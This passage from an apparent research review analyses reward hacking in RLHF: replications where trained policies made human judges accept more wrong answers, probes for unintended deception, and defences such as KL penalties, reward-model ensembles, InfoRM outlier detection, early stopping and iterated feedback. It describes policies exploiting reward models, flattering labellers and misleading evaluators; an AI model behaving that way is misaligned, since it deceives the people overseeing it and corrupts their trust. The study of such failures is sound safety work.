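Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. On QuALITY, the share of errors that people accepted rose most with the task-specific reward model, from 41.0% to 65.1%. That model was also trained without the stories, so the same objection probably applies, but nobody has tested it.

The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But they did not retrain the programming model, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The remaining result is a large increase in the rate at which people accepted errors, from 29.6% to 47.9%. However, the reward came from two simple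 tests, so this is evidence about optimizing a weak check, and a reward model trained on human comparisons might behave differently.

They did not repeat the human study either, so the corrected policy's remaining errors might still have become more convincing. Suppose people accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, people would believe about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers, down from 24. The policy would be more useful overall, but people would be worse at spotting its mistakes. A rise in accuracy alone therefore does not show that a policy has stopped misleading people.

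Wen and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity to detect misleading outputs. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own programming model it did little better than guessing. They took this as a sign that unintended deception is harder to detect. Another explanation is that the programs contained ordinary mistakes that simple tests happened to miss, in which case a probe for deliberate deception should detect nothing.

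### Checks for failures and successes

Several inexpensive checks would have exposed the problems with QuALITY before the human study began. Most are equally useful when an experiment is reported as a success.

| Check | What it shows about QuALITY | What it could reveal about a reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Read complete inputs exactly as each model receives them | The policy saw a tenth of an average story, the reward model none | A prompt that gives away the answer |
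| Estimate the best score the inputs allow | About 56%, compared with a starting score of 52% | A test that rewards guessing or superficial cues |
| Count the starting model's answers | It chose B 88.5% of the time | A weak starting model that exaggerates the gain |
| Repeat the training with different seeds | The size of the original drop in accuracy remains uncertain | A lucky run |
| Tune each setup equally | Chandna and colleagues retuned training for the new model | Extra tuning for the method the researchers prefer |

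To test whether an RLHF result is reliable, researchers need to repeat the training as well as the human judgements. Wen and colleagues compared each judge's error rate before and after RLHF and found that it rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setting. The result therefore did not depend on a few easily misled judges. But if all the judges assessed the same trained policy, we can't tell from their agreement whether another training run would produce a similar one.

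Chandna and colleagues do not report the spread across seeds for the corrected experiment. Each run with full stories took eight A100 processors about three days, and they could do only one at a time. Luck is unlikely to explain the 23-point gain, which is much larger than the 5-point standard deviation between seeds in the least favourable estimate for RL training. It could much more easily explain a change of 2 points, like the drop in the original experiment.

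The corrected policy started at 49% accuracy, but a capable model with the full story in front of it should do better than that on a question with two options. Chandna and colleagues attribute the low score mostly to limited supervised fine-tuning, and expect more effort would raise it. Some of the gain from RL might therefore be available without RL, which would fit Gleave's view that RLHF is quickest at bringing out existing skills. The run shows that the corrected reward could teach the policy to answer correctly, but the gain over a well-prepared reference model might be much smaller than 23 points.

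Researchers tend to look for bugs only when a result surprises them. A developer whose run fails will usually debug the code until it works, and may never publish the failed attempts. Researchers who are looking for failures have an incentive not to debug, because a bug can produce the result they hoped to find.

One case can't establish what share of reported failures come from faulty experiments, especially one that Chandna and colleagues investigated because something looked odd. It also doesn't bear on results from separate setups, such as Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human study, with or without the corrections. Researchers could train Llama 3.1 with the old and new instructions, each with shortened and full stories, using three seeds for every combination. If each run used as many GPU-hours as Chandna and colleagues report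 for a full-story run, the 12 runs would take only about 7,000 GPU-hours, less than 2% of what Khatri and colleagues used for ScaleRL. The original human study took 150 hours of people's time, and a study of similar size could test whether the accurate policies also make people worse at recognising errors.

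## Do KL penalties, reward-model ensembles and early stopping work?

A policy can exploit a fixed reward model even when the code is correct and every model receives the full text. To limit this, developers can use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model, combine several reward models, or stop training before quality falls. They can also bound the reward, as Fu and colleagues did.

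### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty weights against one reward model. The gold score at a given KL distance was about the same for every weight. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, so a developer could have reached the same score by removing the penalty and stopping the run at the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on other training settings.

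At the same KL distance, however, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy reward than those trained without one, and so a larger gap between proxy and gold. In an online discussion of the result, a reader pointed out that the two procedures must produce different policies with the same gold score. The reader expected the gold scores to diverge as the proxy improved, because with a perfect proxy any extra proxy reward would be extra quality. The reply was a guess that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL distance, and that the extra steps might further exploit the proxy.

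The formula for the ideal policy suggests why the proxy scores differ. The reweighted reference model has the highest proxy reward of any policy at a given KL distance. A run without a penalty passes through that distance quickly, and some of its drift may not raise the proxy reward. A penalised run stays near that distance for longer and can replace such drift with changes that do. With this proxy, those changes apparently did not improve quality.

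The penalty also has little effect at the start of training. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited a reward model to favour headers, bold text and lists, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy under three penalty weights. Early in training, formatting increased at about the same rate under all three. Quadrupling the weight cut the eventual increase by about half, whereas the ideal formula predicts a cut of three-quarters. Strengthening the penalty may therefore give less protection than the formula implies.

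What the penalty costs depends on the reference model. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad response, and the reward model correctly scores the good one a point higher. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the good response by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>. To write it 90% of the time, the policy needs roughly these values:

| Good response's share under the reference model | Largest β that allows 90% | KL distance at 90% |
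|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 8.0 |

A β of 0.46 is weak enough for the first case, but in the second case the policy would write the good response only 8% of the time. A weaker penalty would fix that, but an exploit with the same starting probability and score would become just as common as the good response, because for a given β the formula depends only on those two quantities. Better supervised fine-tuning avoids this trade-off by making good responses more common before RL begins.

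Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the KL penalty doesn't correct the reward model either. The responses in the preference data usually come from another model, so a reward model can misscore even responses that the reference model often generates.

### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*k*</sub>:

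$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The variance-penalised score is low when the models disagree, and λ sets how much disagreement costs. With five reward models and λ = 0.5, three hypothetical responses might score as follows:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
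|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Exploits one model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Exploits all five | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The second response has a higher mean score than the sound answer because one large error outweighs four accurate scores. The other two rules reject the second response, but none of the three rejects the third.

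Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design with open models. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. Their main ensembles had five reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In one condition they also flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate.

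In the best-of-*n* experiments, each response was selected from up to 12,500 samples. At 12,500, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no overoptimization with clean or noisy labels, but mean scoring showed some when the labels were noisy.

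With PPO and no KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, and its policy was much worse. The ensemble therefore allowed a penalty 20 times weaker, which matters most when the reference model is poor.

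These gains may overstate the benefit of ensembles. Coste and colleagues compared policies at the end of a fixed budget, when those trained on single reward models had often passed their peak, so stopping earlier would have recovered part of the difference. Random label flips also imitate careless labellers but not labellers who share a taste for long answers, which every model in an ensemble would learn.

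### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models in each set of 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. On Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

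Disagreements between reward models make an ensemble useful, and separate pretraining produces more of them. A larger reward model rated best-of-*n* summaries above the reference model's 85.3% of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter reward model chose them, 87.3% when the choice was made by five that shared pretraining, and 90% when it was made by five pretrained separately. Under RL, the score from the larger model often fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and in many runs with ensembles that shared pretraining. With separately pretrained ensembles, it happened only at the smallest size.

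Few developers can afford to pretrain five models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs, such as one network with several output layers, a small set of added weights for each member, or a single model that averages the weights of several. These designs save money largely by sharing one pretrained model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that varying the pretrained model was most useful. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles also shared a pretrained model.

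Reward models pretrained separately still shared some errors. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the preference data. After RL against the separately pretrained ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Labellers had shown no preference for lists, so the error seems to come from how the reward models generalised. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made it easier to avoid contradicting the source.

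Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for examples far from their training data, where all the members can be wrong in the same direction. RL moves the policy towards producing such examples.

### A reward model that discards information

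Another approach tries to stop the reward model from learning irrelevant features. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose InfoRM, which compresses each response into a short list of numbers, *s*, and computes the reward from that list alone. The encoder outputs a normal distribution for *s*, and training maximises

$$\log \sigma\big(r(s_w)-r(s_l)\big) \;-\; c\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

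The first term rewards correct predictions of labellers' choices. The second penalises the list for carrying information about the response. It measures how far the list's distribution is from a standard normal, which is the distribution the list would have every time if it revealed nothing about the response. Keeping a feature that doesn't help to predict preferences therefore increases the penalty without improving the predictions. But length does help when labellers slightly favour longer answers, so the method can't be relied on to remove that bias.

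GPT-4 compared a policy trained with InfoRM against one trained with a standard reward model. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Policy | Helpfulness: against a standard reward model | Helpfulness: against a standard reward model with a KL penalty | Harmlessness: against a standard reward model with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
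| Llama 2 7B | 58.5, 13.9 | 64.4, 9.9 | 34.9, 28.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5, 20.1 | 63.1, 12.1 | 25.1, 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5, 8.6 | 70.5, 9.1 | 37.6, 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.1, 13.4 | 62.1, 14.7 | 29.7, 37.8 |

InfoRM did clearly better than an ordinary KL penalty on helpfulness prompts. On harmlessness prompts, the KL penalty did about as well as InfoRM, and on Qwen it did better. InfoRM also beat the standard policy trained without a penalty, but part of that lead comes from comparing final checkpoints, because the standard policy's win rate had dropped sharply late in training.

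Miao and colleagues also use the compressed lists to detect hacking. They compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the lists for the reference model's responses, then measure how far each new response is from them:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

If each list held only one number, *D* would be that number's distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the reference model's lists are roughly normally distributed, *D*² follows a known distribution, which gives a cutoff that 99% of reference responses would fall within. The detector flags any response beyond that cutoff. The share of responses flagged is called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), and it should be about 1% before training.

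In runs with the standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off-topic, verbose or repetitive, and these responses tended to be outliers in InfoRM's internal representation. Outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacking, so the detector depends on InfoRM.

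MOP measures unfamiliarity, though, so a bad habit already common in the reference model will not raise it, and an unusually good answer might. Miao and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of *D* from the reward during RL. On all four models, InfoRM with this penalty won more comparisons than it lost against the standard reward model with a KL penalty, even on harmlessness prompts. They cite the low MOP in these runs as further evidence that the penalty works, but the penalty directly lowers the distance that MOP measures, so a developer who trains with it needs another way to detect reward hacking.

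### Finding the peak without a gold scorer

Early stopping requires some measure of quality other than the proxy reward. Human comparisons are the most direct, and a developer may need relatively few because quality changes slowly near the peak. Under Gao and colleagues' RL formula, which measures distance as the square root of KL distance, a run that stops at half the peak's distance achieves 85% of the maximum gain, while one that goes twice as far as the peak achieves 61%. The earlier checkpoint is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure.

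Suppose a developer saves checkpoints at steps 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. If the peak lies in that range and the formula holds, at least one checkpoint keeps 94% of the best gain. Comparing each checkpoint with the reference model on 800 prompts would take 4,000 judgements and give win rates with a standard error of about 1.8 points. This plan would miss a peak before step 250, and it works only if the judges can recognise the exploit.

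Measuring reward hacking with a second reward model costs far less than using human raters. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, then used one for RL and the other for measurement. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two models shared pretraining, so the second probably shared some of the first one's errors and understated the hacking.

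Their own results support this suspicion. They measured less hacking when the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles than when it was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. A developer has good reason to stop training if a second reward model's score falls, but a score that keeps rising is weak evidence that quality is rising too, especially when the two models share data or pretraining.

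Drift from the original model can be measured without judging the quality of the output. The two sizes of policy that Gao and colleagues tested peaked at nearly the same KL distance. A developer could therefore use human judges to locate the peak once and reuse that distance in later runs with the same reward model and algorithm, but would have to measure it again for a new reward model.

Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble is another warning sign. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold under mean scoring but only about 20% under variance-penalised scoring. Variance will not reveal habits such as the lists, so a developer needs to measure those separately.

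Some developers fix the amount of training in advance. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used preference rewards only in the last few hundred steps of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, because longer use led to reward hacking. A schedule like this limits training against the reward model without requiring developers to detect reward hacking. It is consistent with Karpathy's estimate of how long RLHF can run, but each developer still has to find the limit by experiment.

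### Can tests of the reward model predict failure?

The usual way to predict, before training a policy, whether a reward model will produce a good one is to measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. Lambert and Calandra (2023) report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that this accuracy tops out at about 60–75%. They argue that people wrongly assume it rises together with the reward during RL and the final model's performance. For example, InfoRM's reward model for Mistral was 73.6% accurate on helpfulness pairs and the standard one 73.7%, but they produced very different policies.

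In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured reward models with 12 metrics in 12 domains, then used them to train policies and had people vote on the results. According to Wang and colleagues, accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the policies' performance. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing between reward models.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), another benchmark, shows that benchmark scores may be of little use for comparing strong reward models. Eight strong reward models suited to the policy being trained scored from 55.5 to 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them with PPO scored only from 59.5 to 60.7. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.22, and the lowest-scoring reward model produced the best PPO policy. The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-*n* results was 0.35.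 With eight models and such small differences, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. A benchmark can still be used to identify bad reward models, even if it can't rank the good ones.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims to correlate much more strongly with best-of-*n* and PPO results than other benchmarks do. It tests how well reward models capture individual users' preferences, so it may not have the same advantage in predicting general quality.

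Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores good and bad responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with an accurate reward model can be very slow. Suppose a policy writes a good response and a mediocre one equally often and almost never writes nonsense. One reward model scores the good response 0.51, the mediocre one 0.50 and nonsense −1, so it ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, −1 and 0, which wrongly puts nonsense above the mediocre response. If each response has its own adjustable parameter, the first gradient step is 200 times as large with the flawed reward model, because it scores the two responses the policy usually writes 2 points apart instead of 0.01.

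Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed for any fixed gain in quality is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but the paper reports consistent results in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training on a proxy with higher variance produced a better policy than training on the true reward. Two policies can also improve at different speeds under the same reward model because they produce different responses, so a benchmark that gives each reward model a single score cannot capture this.

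A slow run can look like a failed one because quality barely changes. A reward model with a wider spread of scores, or an algorithm such as GRPO that rescales them, may speed it up. But a wider spread only helps if the scores are accurate. The starting covariance between quality and reward reflects both the spread and the accuracy of the scores.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Wang and colleagues turned this covariance into a forecast. When a developer edits or replaces a reward model, the calculation from the theory predicts how much any feature *f* of the responses will change:

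$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here κ reflects how far training moves the policy. The developer can compute the covariance within each prompt without running RL, by sampling about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and scoring them with both reward models.

To test the forecast, they made eight edited copies of a reward model. Each copy changed the scores for a combination of headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained six policies with each copy and with an unedited control, for 54 runs, and fixed their forecasts before the first run. The forecast predicted all 20 changes in formatting whose expected direction was the same for every policy. It explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps. When they replaced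 the reward model with three better ones, it explained 66% without refitting.

Those figures leave out two of the eight edits. With these two, response length grew out of control, and 48% of responses reached the length limit with one edit and 30% with the other. Wang and colleagues had set the exclusion rule in advance, but a developer would particularly want warning of such failures.

They also forecast the gap between the proxy reward and a gold reward from two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six remaining edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the observed ranking had itself reversed. The three replacement reward models kept their order, and the forecast had correctly predicted that each would narrow the gap and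 raise the gold reward early on.

The reversal seems to depend on how far the policy moves. Policies moved farthest after edits that lowered the reward for headers, which they had already learned to use heavily. The covariance changed along with their responses. When Wang and colleagues recalculated it after 400 steps in a follow-up test, the incentive created by lowering the header reward had doubled under one penalty weight and changed sign under a weaker one. They recommend repeating the calculation at a later checkpoint because they cannot yet predict this change before training. All of these results come from one 1.7-billion-parameter policy and one family of proxy reward models.

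## Does fresh feedback during training prevent exploitation?

Penalties, ensembles and early stopping all leave the reward model's errors in place during RL. Greenblatt expected new human feedback to correct them quickly enough to keep the reward model accurate on the current policy's responses. This approach is called online or iterated RLHF, and it repeats five steps:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for a limited time.
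2. Sample pairs of responses from the new policy.
3. Ask labellers which response in each pair is better.
4. Retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, with or without the old ones.
5. Continue training the policy, or return it to an earlier checkpoint, and start again.

RL helps the labellers here, because it makes an exploit more common and therefore easier to find. In the earlier three-response example, the hack starts at 2% of responses and reaches 9% at *t* = 10, so a hundred new samples would contain about nine examples instead of two. Suppose the new labels remove the spurious part of the score, which lowers the hack's reward from 0.64 to 0.24. The policy then trains on the corrected reward for another 10 units of *t*:

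| When labels correct the reward | Quality at that point | After 10 more units, continuing | After 10 units, restarting from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 10 | 0.818 | 0.889 | 0.857 |
| *t* = 50 | 0.471 | 0.784 | 0.857 |

Without correction, quality at *t* = 20 would be 0.780. An early correction lets the policy keep its progress and improve further. By *t* = 50, 86% of responses use the hack, and restarting works better than repairing the policy.

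### Early use with human labellers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* compared offline data, in which labellers see only the starting model's responses, with online data, in which they also see responses the policy produces during training. Its summarisation models did best with online data. But online collection made the software more complicated and the labels harder to check, so the researchers recommended collecting labels in batches.

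In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained in repeated rounds, producing new reward models and policies about once a week. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that Bai's team wanted to make its reward models more reliable for high-scoring responses, which were scarce in the training data. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2 in 2023, using more than a million human comparisons.

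These projects used real human labels, and their models improved. But each round increased the number of labels as well as their freshness, so it is unclear how much freshness contributed to the improvement.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues studied the loop under controlled conditions. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on instructions from a dataset called AlpacaFarm. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. No people took part in the loop. A proxy reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these choices, and a policy trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration, and compared several ways to carry information from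 one round to the next:

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only; mean score; lowest score; one model with averaged weights | Mean scores and averaged weights gave no clear gain over the latest model |
| Policy | Restart from the supervised model; continue from the last policy; start part of the way between the last round's initial and final policies | Restarting was the most robust |

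In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even at large KL distances, regardless of which comparisons their reward model was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round. Wolf and colleagues plot these changes as curves and don't give a percentage for each round. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

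Part of the improvement came from having more data. A reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far had 4,000 by the fourth round, up from 1,000 in the first. Gao and colleagues' proxies needed about 2,000, so the first reward model may have been unusually weak. The best evidence for fresh feedback comes from the reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. They had no more data than the first reward model, yet the policies trained against them avoided the severe decline seen with the first, though this condition had only four seeds. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons all taken from the starting policy would show how much of the remaining gain also depends on freshness.

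Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the difference shrank and then grew again at large KL distances, growing fastest in the first round. A difference between the distributions shows that the proxy and gold scores disagree, but they can also disagree when the distributions match. For example, if gold scores are spread symmetrically around their average, a proxy that ranks every response in exactly the wrong order can have the same distribution.

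With the same labels, reward models with 160 million parameters consistently produced better policies than those with 70 million. At the larger size, using the mean or the lowest score from all the rounds worked nearly as well as keeping all the data. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that larger models need fewer labels, although both reward models are tiny by current standards.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

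Gleave suggested a more cautious loop in his exchange with Greenblatt. The developer trains the policy on the current reward model, collects human feedback on the result, and uses that feedback to correct the reward model. The developer then discards the new policy and resumes training from the previous checkpoint. This can be repeated until labellers approve of the new policy, and only then does the developer move on.

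Rolling back would avoid the lasting effects that Gleave feared from rewarding an exploit, because the policy that learned the exploit would be discarded. It would also help when a policy has nearly stopped producing good responses, as in the late correction above. But it can only undo exploits that labellers notice. If they approve a policy that flatters them, later rounds will return to a checkpoint that already does so.

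Repeated attempts also take more time and labels. If a run has ten stages and each needs three attempts, the developer has to train 30 times and collect 30 batches of labels. Gleave expected the procedure to need much more data than ordinary RLHF, and proposed using the slowdown to measure how serious a reward model's weaknesses are. Greenblatt doubted that the procedure had safety benefits important enough to justify the extra time and data.

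Nobody seems to have tested Gleave's exact procedure. The closest test is Wolf and colleagues' comparison of policies that continued training from one round to the next with policies that restarted each round from the supervised model, rather than from the last good checkpoint. Both groups used fixed-size samples of old and new preference data. The policies that restarted improved in every round. The policies that continued overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which left later training with little to learn from. Returning the policy only part of the way to the supervised model gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover.

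The result supports rolling back when the reward model is rarely updated. It is weaker evidence against continuing with frequent updates, because each policy trained for 6,000 steps before the reward model changed. Full restarts also force each new policy to relearn what the previous one knew, which Gleave's version would partly avoid. Nobody checked whether the continued policies behaved worse on unrelated tasks, which is the lasting harm Gleave had in mind.

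### A policy that shapes its own reward model

Because the policy writes the responses that labellers compare, it also influences what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can make the policy drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. New labels correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other responses that few labels cover. This is close to the worst case Gleave described, a policy that keeps jumping between exploits. Gauthier et al. call this drift "alignment collapse", though it need not be sudden, unlike the collapses described earlier.

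They model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and takes the other's reply into account. Here the policy moves first and the reward model replies by retraining. A policy that anticipated the retraining would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; \mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

where 𝓘 is the change in the reward model's parameters caused by giving this response more weight in its training data, and *ḡ* is the direction of change that most increases the policy's average reward. PPO uses only the first term. The full correction is too expensive for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it. If the reward model learns by predicting true quality *u* directly, the second term becomes

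$$-\big(r(x,y)-u(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

This lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises the reward of underrated ones. True quality is unknown in practice, but a response whose score fell in the reward model's last update was probably overrated. The practical version therefore adds a multiple of the latest change in score to the current score. Suppose one response scores 2.0, down from 2.6, and another scores 1.9, up from 1.8. With a multiplier of 1, their adjusted scores are 1.4 and 2.0, so the policy learns from the second response.

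The game is an imperfect definition of good behaviour because a policy that accounts for retraining still maximises the reward model's score rather than true quality. The policy could gain by writing responses that raise the reward model's scores in general. The simplified correction avoids this incentive by including only how an update changes a response's own score.

In a small simulation, the policy chose a point in ten-dimensional space, and a small neural network served as the reward model, learning to predict the point's quality from five new samples per round. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinary loop approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected loop reached it. Using a larger reward model also largely removed the drift, as did training on all past samples instead of the latest 50. Keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues also found that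 keeping all the old comparisons worked best, so a developer should probably try that before adding a correction.

The language-model experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy on 500 prompts. For each prompt, the policy learned from the best of eight candidate responses, and a frozen copy of the original Llama model supplied the preference labels. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies on 817 questions that test truthfulness.

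| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that consults the labelling model, against the ordinary loop | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction from changes in score, against the ordinary loop | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The version that queries the labelling model has an unfair advantage because it selects using preference information that the ordinary loop lacks. The labelling model also favours text to which it assigns high probability, and it is a copy of the policy's starting point, so querying it may work partly like a KL penalty. The practical version's lead is small and comes from one training seed. The one-sided *p*-value of 0.029 would roughly double in a two-sided test. The practical version's estimates did have the right sign about 93% of the time. The experiment did not compare the ordinary loop with its starting model, so it doesn't show that the ordinary loop had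 drifted.

### Reward models that label their own data

Human labels are expensive, and two other 2026 methods update the reward model during RL without any new ones. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) proposes SAVE, which trains the reward model on the policy's latest responses. SAVE gives the reward model a second output that estimates the average score for each prompt. It labels responses that score well above this estimate as positive and those well below it as negative, and drops the rest. It then trains the reward model to move the two groups' scores further apart.

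SAVE raised average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with it won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length, up from 51.7%. These gains are modest, and they don't show that SAVE corrects exploits. In the three-response example at *t* = 10, the average reward is 0.525. The hack scores 0.64, the good response 0.54 and the mediocre one 0.36. SAVE would make the hack its clearest positive example and might drop the good response for being too close to the average. The paper argues that, under certain conditions, RL finds responses on which the reward model does badly, but finding them is useful only if something then labels them correctly.

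*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model both the text and the hidden states from the policy's last layer, the internal numbers that layer computes for each token. These change as the policy changes, so they could help the reward model keep up. After each policy update, R2M trains a small part of the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating them as preferred and rejected. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores when they are nearly equal.

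The table compares win rates for policies trained with RLOO. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the summarisation figures are for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Reward model that updates its scoring layer on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
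| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Frequent updates to a reward model are not enough, since self-labelling alone helped on one task but did considerably worse than a fixed reward model on the other. The hidden states seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise cut R2M's score on AlpacaEval 2 to 25.4%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy.

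That is good evidence of a better reward model, but weaker evidence of protection against exploitation. R2M policies moved further from the reference model and earned higher rewards, which could mean either safer training or faster overoptimization. Plotting independently judged quality over a much longer run would distinguish the two. Huang and colleagues also prove that R2M has a smaller upper bound on reward error than a fixed reward model, but a smaller maximum doesn't guarantee a smaller error in practice. If the reward model confidently gives an exploit the highest score, R2M labels the exploit as preferred, just as SAVE would.

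### How many labels would be enough?

Greenblatt's claim holds only if labels arrive faster than exploits spread. By a rough calculation, a batch of 1,000 comparisons, or 2,000 responses, has a 95% chance of including at least one example of an exploit that appears in 0.15% of responses. One example probably won't change the reward model much. If correcting it takes about 20 examples, the exploit has to reach 1% of responses before a batch contains enough. To keep the exploit below 10%, the developer must collect that batch before the exploit's odds grow elevenfold from that point.

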